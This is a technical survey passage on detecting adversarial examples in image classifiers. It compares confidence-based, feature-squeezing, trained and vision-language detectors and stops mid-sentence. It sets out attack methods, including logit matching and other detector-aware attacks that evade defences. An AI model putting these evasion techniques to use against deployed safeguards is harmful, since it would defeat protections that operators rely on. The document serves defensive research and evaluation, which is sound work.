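# Detecting adversarial examples with generative models, compared with confidence-based and statistical detectors

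## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detection is scored

An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person would still label it correctly. In the usual example, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the picture now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists demonstrations against spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. It says the gradient-based methods that made deep image classifiers easy to fool date to 2013.

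Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label adversarial examples correctly, but stronger attacks broke most of their attempts. Some then tried what seemed easier, leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a detector that flags suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors proposed within about a year, and many more have followed. Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. One family uses a generative model, which learns what inputs look like and can rebuild an input, score it or produce new ones. How well this family compares with the others depends heavily on which attack the experimenters ran and how they counted the results.

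### The attacker's problem

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition in a form that most papers share. A classifier $g$ gives an input a score $g_k$ for each of $K$ classes and answers with the highest-scoring class. Take a clean example $x$ (an unaltered input of the kind the model's makers built it for) that the classifier correctly puts in class $c$. An altered input $z$ is adversarial if

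$$\arg\max_{k} g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x, z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid inputs, which for images usually means pixel values between 0 and 1, and $d$ is a distance. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Because a label flips all at once, the first condition gives an attacker no slope to follow. The attacker therefore picks a loss $L$, a smooth quantity that grows as the classifier's support for the right class shrinks, and solves

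$$\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} L(g(z), c) \quad \text{such that} \quad d(x, z) \le \epsilon.$$

This untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Targeted attacks tend to need a larger change and to succeed less often, according to *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021).

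The distance is nearly always one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) compare in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which can stay small even when many pixels change slightly. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in an 8-bit image move by up to eight of its 256 levels. A budget means little without its norm and its dataset. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is common on MNIST (70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, close to pure black and white), but it would badly distort an image from CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) or ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Carlini and Wagner also warn that no norm measures human perception perfectly, so "a person would still label it correctly"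 is a separate condition, which staying within the budget makes likely but does not guarantee.

Small changes to each input coordinate can be enough to change a classifier's output because their effects add up over many coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ the average size of a weight. The effect grows with $n$, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$ the total moves by more than 10. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks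 behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and with $\epsilon = 0.007$ they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply; FGSM keeps only the direction and spends the whole budget on every pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack at the centre of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

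$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

It normally starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker restarts it several times.

The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$, where $\ell$ falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and the constant $c$ (here a weight, not a class) sets the balance between the two terms. Another setting, $\kappa$, sets the margin by which the target class's score must exceed the others. This matters for detectors that rely on low confidence, because an attacker can reach high confidence with a somewhat larger change.

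Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in a row with no settings to tune: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's answers to queries. When they ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower than the published figure for 13 of them. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, but it falls short of that for a detector. AutoAttack as published optimises against the classifier alone, so a detector that catches its output has been tested only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

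### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An attacker without white-box access can also train a substitute model for the same task, create adversarial examples against it, and send them to the real target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models that learned the same task.

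Attackers can differ in how much they know about a detector, and Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper distinguishes three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and is unaware that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector, including its parameters, and tries to evade both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but doesn't have the trained detector, so they build a substitute and rely on attacks against it transferring to the original. Carlini and Wagner test zero-knowledge attacks first, because a detector that misses these has already failed. They test the perfect-knowledge attack next, since the limited-knowledge attack is informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

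Most comparisons need only distinguish fixed attacks from adaptive ones. A fixed attack is designed against the classifier without regard to the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, and the attacker typically adds the detector's score to the quantity being optimised.

The labels in papers don't reliably show which of these took place. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers, uses "limited knowledge" for an attacker who has the whole classifier but is unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner call this a zero-knowledge attacker. "White-box" is even less reliable, since it often means access to the classifier only. A better guide is whether the attacker's objective, as described in the methods section, included the detector's score.

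### Where a detector gets its evidence

The classifier's output is the easiest evidence to obtain. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and a confidence-based detector checks for probabilities that are unusually low or evenly spread, or for a prediction that changes after slight blurring, added noise or a reduction in the image's colour depth. This method doesn't need a second model, but it may require running the classifier several times.

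A feature-statistics detector uses the network's hidden activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes between the pixels and the final probabilities. The detector records how these activations are distributed for clean examples, usually class by class, and tests whether a new input's activations are unusual by comparison. An adversarial example that the classifier labels "truck" with high confidence may still have activations unlike those for ordinary images of trucks.

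The remaining source is a generative model that is trained on clean examples and plays no part in the classification. Natural examples lie in a small region of input space called the data manifold, while nearly every other possible grid of pixels is meaningless static. If an attack pushes an image off the manifold, a good model of the manifold should fit the image badly. Four kinds of generative model recur in this work.

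- An autoencoder consists of two networks that learn together. One squeezes the input into a short code and the other rebuilds the input from the code. With only clean examples to practise on, the pair should rebuild familiar inputs well and others poorly, and the distance between an input and its rebuilt version is the reconstruction error.
- A variational autoencoder turns the input into a range of likely codes, and training keeps those codes close to a simple known distribution. One can therefore draw a code at random and decode it into a new image, or compute a rough score of how probable the model finds a given input.
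- A generative adversarial network (GAN) pits a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. A basic GAN has no way to encode an existing image, so rebuilding one means searching for the code whose output comes closest.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its makers add noise to clean images and train a network to predict what they added; starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, the network then produces a new image. To rebuild an existing image, one adds a moderate amount of noise and runs the removal from there.

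Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, point to arguments that some adversarial examples lie inside the data distribution rather than off the manifold, so a general model of natural images would not detect them. Class-conditional reconstruction is one way to address this. The detector reconstructs the input as a member of one class, usually the predicted one, so a natural image of a cat labeled "truck" should still match its reconstruction poorly.

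*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) sorts the field in much the same way, into autoencoder reconstruction, distributional analysis and prediction differences, but adds learned classifiers as a fourth group. Such a trained detector is a separate classifier that learns to tell clean from adversarial examples. Its input can be pixels, activations or reconstruction errors, so it differs from the other groups in needing adversarial examples for training. It may therefore learn patterns specific to the attacks in its training set.

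### From a score to an alarm

Nearly all these methods give each input a single score, with higher scores more suspicious, and flag inputs that score above a threshold $\theta$. Researchers usually set the threshold using only clean examples. They run the detector on a validation set of clean inputs kept out of training and set $\theta$ at a chosen percentile of the scores. Qin and colleagues use the 95th percentile, so 5% of clean validation images score above the threshold, and the false positive rate, the share of clean examples that the detector flags, is about 5% on similar data. They did not tune this percentile, and they note that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is.

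The percentile threshold is easy to estimate for a 5% false positive rate but becomes hard to estimate as the rate gets very low. With 1,000 validation images, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the single highest-scoring image. With 10,000 images, about ten score above the threshold, and that count would vary by about three between samples by chance. The chosen rate also holds only while incoming clean data resemble the validation set.

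A batch test judges a group of inputs together and sets its threshold by shuffling, as described in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The defender keeps a reference set of clean examples, collects a window of incoming queries, and computes a statistic for how much the two groups differ. The defender then pools the groups, splits the pool at random into two new groups, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the original value exceeds all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the shuffled values, the test raises an alarm for that window. The error rate $\alpha$ applies to each window, so it cannot be compared directly with a rate per image. An alarm does not identify which image is adversarial, and a harmless change in the incoming data can also trigger one.

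### Counting hits and misses

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. It is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags every input catches every attack. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

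AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how a detector performs at the only thresholds anybody would use. Suppose detector A scores 90% of adversarial examples above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image, while detector B scores all adversarial examples above 90% of clean images and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 90% of attacks and B catches none. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a study of common errors in the field, recommends computing the area only up to false positive rates that an operator could tolerate.

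Another complication comes from attacks that fail. An attacker who alters 1,000 images may find that the classifier still labels 700 of them correctly. Those 700 did no harm, and by definition they are not adversarial examples. Suppose the detector flags 270 of the 300 successful ones and 140 of the failures. Counted over all attempts its detection rate is 41%, which looks dismal; over the attacks that mattered it is 90%. Qin and colleagues, in the capsule-network experiments that introduced the measure, therefore report the undetected rate, the share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and escape the detector:

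$$R_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq y_i \ \text{and} \ s(x'_i) \le \theta\big],$$

where $f(x'_i)$ is the classifier's label for the $i$-th altered input, $y_i$ the true label and $s$ the detector's score. In the example it is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. For a targeted attack the first condition becomes $f(x'_i) = t_i$, the attacker's chosen label. The undetected rate measures classifier and detector jointly, so a classifier that is hard to fool will have a low one even with a useless detector attached. It needs the attack's plain success rate beside it (30% here) before it can tell anyone what the detector contributed.

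### When attacks are rare

Experiments usually mix clean and adversarial examples in roughly equal numbers. A deployed system may see one attack in ten thousand inputs or fewer, and then the quantity an operator cares about is precision, the share of alarms that are real. With $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are adversarial,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}.$$

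If a service receives one million images a day, 100 of them adversarial, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 99 attacks and raises about 50,000 false alarms, which is 5% of the 999,900 clean images. Only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. If a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% without reducing the detection rate, the detector still catches 99 attacks but raises only about 1,000 false alarms.

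| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 49.8% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one detection a day and barely change the last column. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about computer break-ins, using an example with a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate had to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms were real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

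AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) varied the ratio of normal to adversarial examples from 1:1 to 10:1 and found AUROC nearly constant. Recent work on related problems shows that a detector can have a high AUROC but low precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. Precision can also change which detector looks better. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on spotting AI-generated images, a single detector had a precision of 57% at a prevalence of 1%, while an ensemble had a precision of 13% because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

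One remedy is to check fewer inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. A case described by NIST gives some idea of the effect. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples, about 2%, among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. On those pages, a detector with 99% detection and 5% false positives would raise 99 correct alarms and 225 false ones, so about 31% of its alarms would be correct.

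That estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a false positive rate measured on ordinary inputs also holds for inputs that are already hard for a model. It did not hold in the study of hijacked agents, where at one threshold the detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of harmless cases that resembled attacks. The phishing attackers had also mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images, without gradients or an ℓ∞ budget, so a 99% detection rate measured on PGD might not have applied to them at all.

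## Detectors that read the classifier's confidence and predictions

The cheapest detectors use numbers that the classifier has already computed. A network first gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a detector flags an input when it is unusually low. Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, takes account of every class. It is 0 when one class holds all the probability and, with three classes, about 1.10 when all three are equal, so here high values are suspicious. Take an invented example, a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes:

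| Image of a cat | Cat | Dog | Truck | Maximum probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Attack that stops just after the label flips | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Attack that spends its whole budget | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Either score would detect the attack that stops early but not the other attack, because that one leaves the classifier with higher confidence in the wrong class than it originally had in the right one.

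PGD tends to produce adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, because it keeps increasing the classifier's loss after the label has flipped. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports that an ImageNet classifier's average confidence was about 75% on clean images and 99.7% on images altered by the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. Some attacks produce examples with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was about 40% for an attack that changes only a few pixels, compared with 92% for clean images.

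In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured how poorly the maximum softmax probability detects a fixed PGD attack. Its AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At 8/255, the classifier was nearly always more confident on an attacked image than on a clean one. A defender could flag excessive confidence instead, which would work well against that attack, but an attacker can evade this rule by stopping at an ordinary level of confidence.

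Attackers do even better when they know the detector's score. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), the attack on each detector included that detector's own score. On three image datasets, between 97% and 99.9% of successful adversarial examples got past a detector based on maximum softmax probability. The energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, did no better.

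### Feature squeezing

If confidence can be forged, a defender can check whether the prediction survives a harmless change to the image. Xu and colleagues reasoned that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. Their detector removes some of the detail and compares the answers:

1. Run the classifier on the image and keep the full vector of probabilities, $g(x)$.
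2. Make a "squeezed" copy. One squeezer reduces colour depth: to keep $i$ bits, it multiplies each pixel value (between 0 and 1) by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides again. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A third, non-local means, looks for similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them.
3. Run the same classifier on the squeezed copy.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two probability vectors, $\|g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1$. The result lies between 0 and 2.
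5. Repeat with other squeezers, keep the largest score, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

Suppose squeezing changes the prediction for the confidently misclassified cat from (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) to (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The score is then 1.84. If squeezing changes the clean cat's prediction from (0.94, 0.04, 0.02) to the same values, the score is 0.08.

Different squeezers work against different attacks, so Xu and colleagues combined several. On MNIST, reducing each pixel to pure black or white erases a change of 0.3 to any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, which includes most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. This does little against an attack that changes a few pixels completely, but median smoothing removes those specks.

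In their 2017 tests, the combined detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. The tests used fixed attacks, each with 100 starting images. At a stricter false positive rate of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell to 61.9%.

The CIFAR-10 average also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks were versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which the detector caught at least 98% of the time. It caught only 55% of the examples from the basic iterative method and 21% of those from FGSM. Those two attacks were the fastest, at 0.2 and 0.02 seconds per image, while the Carlini–Wagner versions took between 10 seconds and 7 minutes. Xu and colleagues suspected that the two fast attacks made larger changes than the squeezers could undo.

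Another weakness is that a high threshold can let adversarial images through. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST, because squeezing hardly affects a clean digit, but it had to be 1.14 on CIFAR-10 to keep false alarms near 5%. At 1.14, the detector would miss an adversarial image whose probability is split evenly between the right class and a wrong one if squeezing returns all the probability to the right class, because the score would be only 1.0. A plain confidence threshold might catch that image, so the two methods complement each other to some extent against fixed attacks.

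Xu and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade the detector, using a method from He and colleagues, who argued more broadly that combining weak defences does not make a strong one. The method adds the squeezing score to the Carlini–Wagner objective as a penalty. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on 68% of MNIST images when any wrong label counted as success. Randomising the cutoff that turns pixels black or white lowered this to 17%, but an attack prepared against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%. With changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, the attack on the version with a fixed cutoff succeeded only 1% of the time.

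That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack searched without a limit on its changes and the experimenters clipped them afterwards. A serious attacker would search within the limit from the start. The experimenters also ran this test only on MNIST, not on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors, which have much looser thresholds.

Kalita and Singh revisited the idea in 2026 with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of changes that don't alter the predicted label and one minus the average shift in top confidence. Under the same PGD attacks that reduced softmax AUROC down to 0.023, the score's AUROC was 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at the three budgets.

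They also explain why such a score helps here and not elsewhere. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top two logits and $\Delta$ the vector of changes that an operation makes to the logits. The label can flip only if the winner's loss and a rival's gain together cover the gap, which implies

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

On clean images, $\Delta$ added almost no information about whether a prediction was correct once $\gamma$ was known (AUROC 0.515). Because the ordinary output already contains the gap, the consistency score was worse than softmax at detecting misclassified clean images, and for convolutional networks it required 8 to 15 times as much computation. An attack inflates the gap, and the response to small changes then becomes useful. Kalita and Singh found that an attacker who penalises instability can still evade the detector, but far fewer of these attacks fool the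 classifier.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise as the probe and measured logits instead of probabilities. They assumed that common attacks find changes that overfit to one exact image, so that a little noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class. For the predicted class $y$ and any other class $i$, their statistic is

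$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big) - \big(z_i(x) - z_y(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is random noise and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ an average over many samples of it. In words, it is the amount of the predicted class's lead over class $i$ that noise takes away. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues standardised the statistic for each pair, using clean training images. They flagged an input if the result exceeded a threshold $\tau_{y,i}$ for any $i$. The class that exceeded its threshold by most then served as a guess at the true label.

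They reported detecting 99% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with under 1% false positives. They also reported 99% detection on ImageNet at 2/255, and said that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the way around it by regrouping the formula:

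$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1:\ \text{sensitivity to noise}} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2:\ \text{confidence}}.$$

The first term is large if noise tends to change the prediction, and the second if the classifier is very sure of it. Some invented numbers for images that the classifier labels "truck" show how standard attacks give themselves away:

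| Image labelled "truck" | Lead over "cat" before noise ($s_2$) | Average lead after noise ($-s_1$) | Statistic ($s_1 + s_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real truck | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| A cat altered by PGD | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| A cat altered by Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| A cat altered to imitate the truck's logits, with and without noise | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

PGD produces abnormal confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack, when it minimizes the change to the image, stops so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes the image back across it. Roth and colleagues tried a detector-aware attack that averaged PGD's gradients over random noise (expectation over transformation). This lowered $s_1$ but left PGD's excessive $s_2$ in place, so the attack mostly failed.

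Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$, so that the altered image $x'$ got the same logits as a normal member of that class. They tested a claimed detection rate of 71.4% for a standard wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. (This is well below 99%, and probably refers to the original paper's own detector-aware attack.) Logit matching cut detection to 17% when the defence used one source of noise. With ten sources, the defence needed thousands of noisy copies per image, but detection was only 10% because it had to loosen its thresholds to keep false positives constant. When they also averaged the matching objective over noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate, and the attack fooled the classifier every time.

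Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), so the break doesn't depend on one team's implementation. Logit matching is harder against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how useful the test is for such a classifier.

### Detectors trained on adversarial examples

Trained detectors learn from examples how adversarial inputs differ from clean ones, whereas all the detectors so far start from a theory of that difference. Xu and colleagues describe two early designs. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to a middle layer of the classifier and trained it to label inputs as clean or adversarial. They kept the classifier's weights fixed, so its accuracy on clean inputs doesn't change. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier's output and retrained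 the whole model, which reduces its accuracy on clean inputs.

Both depend on the attack that supplies their training examples. For instance, PGD with an ℓ∞ budget often moves many pixels to the limit, and a detector that learns this pattern can miss an attack that spreads its changes differently. Xu and colleagues warned about this overfitting in 2017, and it still appears in recent results.

Training a detector on attacks designed to fool only the classifier also gives little protection against attacks designed to fool both. *Learning to Verify* tested a simple detector, a logistic regression trained on the classifier's activations. When the attack targeted the detector's score, 98% to 100% of successful adversarial examples evaded detection. Three papers from late 2026, all by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, address different parts of the problem.

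### GraphRectify: moving a detector to another network

A detector trained on one classifier's activations stops working when a new classifier replaces it, because the new network represents images differently. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to keep most of the old detector.

Their detector takes activations from four stages of the network and compresses each into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It links the nodes according to how similar they are, lets linked nodes exchange information twice, and produces a probability that the input is adversarial. To move it to a new classifier, they freeze this graph part and train only the layers that create the new nodes, along with a small correction:

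$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\big(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\big).$$

Here $v_i^{\text{new}}$ and $v_i^{\text{old}}$ are the nodes that the two networks produce for the same image at stage $i$, and $R_i$ is a small trained network. The tanh function keeps each correction between −0.1 and 0.1. Every image needs a reference from the old network, so the defender must keep running that network after replacing it.

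Training used only PGD. The final tests used four attacks designed to raise the classifier's loss and make the detector output "clean": FGSM, PGD, and variants of AutoAttack's PGD and of Carlini–Wagner, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Averaged over three datasets, three pairs of networks and five amounts of training data, GraphRectify had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299 for the old detector reused without adaptation. GraphRectify's gain over training from scratch was largest between dissimilar networks, from a ResNet to a MobileNet (0.850 against 0.781). With only 1% of the new network's training data, training from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764).

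The comparison between the two training methods is fair, since both faced the same attacks, but the absolute figures are less convincing. One-step FGSM reduced GraphRectify's AUROC to 0.836, while the 100-step attack reduced it only to 0.912, although a longer search should normally be at least as effective. A likely reason is that the objective gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so an attack can keep improving its objective by increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong label after the label has flipped. An attacker who put more weight on evasion might do considerably better. The paper also reports no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, only AUROC and an accuracy of 70.8% at the default threshold.

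### Signature-guided verification

*Learning to Verify* trains the detector against attackers who know about it. The deployed classifier stays fixed, and a second classifier, the verifier, starts as a copy of it. The detector's score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the deployed classifier's answer, and each predicted class has its own threshold.

During training, each hard example pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong class, pushes the verifier away from the true class, and imitates the wrong class's "activation signature". This signature is a set of up to 256 activation values that best distinguish true members of the class from images that only appear to belong. The verifier then learns to label these examples correctly. The defender discards the signatures after training, and checking an image takes one pass through each network.

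The bypass rates below are the shares of successful adversarial examples that each detector accepted. Every attack targeted the detector it was tested against, and the detection thresholds allowed roughly 5% false positives.

| Dataset | Verifier, PGD (ℓ∞) | Verifier, Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | Maximum softmax, PGD (ℓ∞) | Trained on activations, PGD (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
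| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The verifier had nearly the same results on two ℓ∞ attacks it had not seen in training as on PGD. It improves on the older scores, but more than half of the attacks still succeed. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected only 21.5% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10.

The ℓ2 results again depend on the training attacks, though the budgets complicate the comparison. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is large for a CIFAR-10 image, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. The same change to an STL-10 image at its original 96 by 96 pixels gives a distance of 5.2. If the experiment used that size, the ℓ2 attack was relatively weak on STL-10, which could explain the much lower bypass rate.

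Most of the benefit comes from training against detector-aware attacks. In one comparison, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 without this training. The signatures that give the method its name improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection worse. Leaving them out lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%.

### Response profiles of vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in a shared space, where a picture is close to a description of it. They can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare the image with 70 general prompts in seven groups (animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants) and condense all the similarities, not just the highest, into 43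 numbers. These measure how strongly the image matches each group, whether related prompts give similar results, how far the similarities differ from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. A small network trained on clean and adversarial images turns the 43 numbers into a score.

With a separate detector trained for each fixed attack, AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995 across three datasets and three versions of the model. Detectors trained only on PGD scored between 0.901 and 0.998 on four other attacks, one of which bends the image instead of changing pixel values directly. Testing on an attack other than the training attack could noticeably lower AUROC. On CIFAR-10, with one of the models, it fell from 0.996 to 0.904 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

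Maximum softmax probability varied more, from 0.58 to nearly 1.00, but it sometimes beat the profile. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 0.970 to the profile's 0.910 on AutoAttack with one model. These high scores do not necessarily contradict Kalita and Singh's low ones. The paper uses the top probability itself as the baseline score, so if higher values count as more suspicious, the baseline flags overconfidence.

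Detector-aware attacks reduced the profile's average AUROC to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. It still beat four detectors based on the geometry of the model's image representations, including Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality, the best of which averaged 0.693 and 0.752. The paper describes the attacks only as including "detector-aware optimization" and gives no objective for them, so it's hard to judge how much more a determined attacker could achieve. The full method takes about 29 milliseconds per image on an A100 processor, compared with 6 for the softmax score, mainly because the model must process three altered copies as well as the original. Adding the stability measurements from those copies to the basic group statistics raised detection of PGD attacks from 74% to 88% at a 5% false positive rate, more than any other single addition.

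## Detectors that measure statistics of hidden features

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations of one hidden layer for an input $x$. Many feature-statistics detectors use the last hidden layer, where a trained classifier tends to place images of the same class close together. The early methods differ mainly in how they test whether $\phi(x)$ falls among the activations of clean examples.

### Kernel density

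Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how many training images lie near the input. If the classifier labels $x$ as class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, the score is

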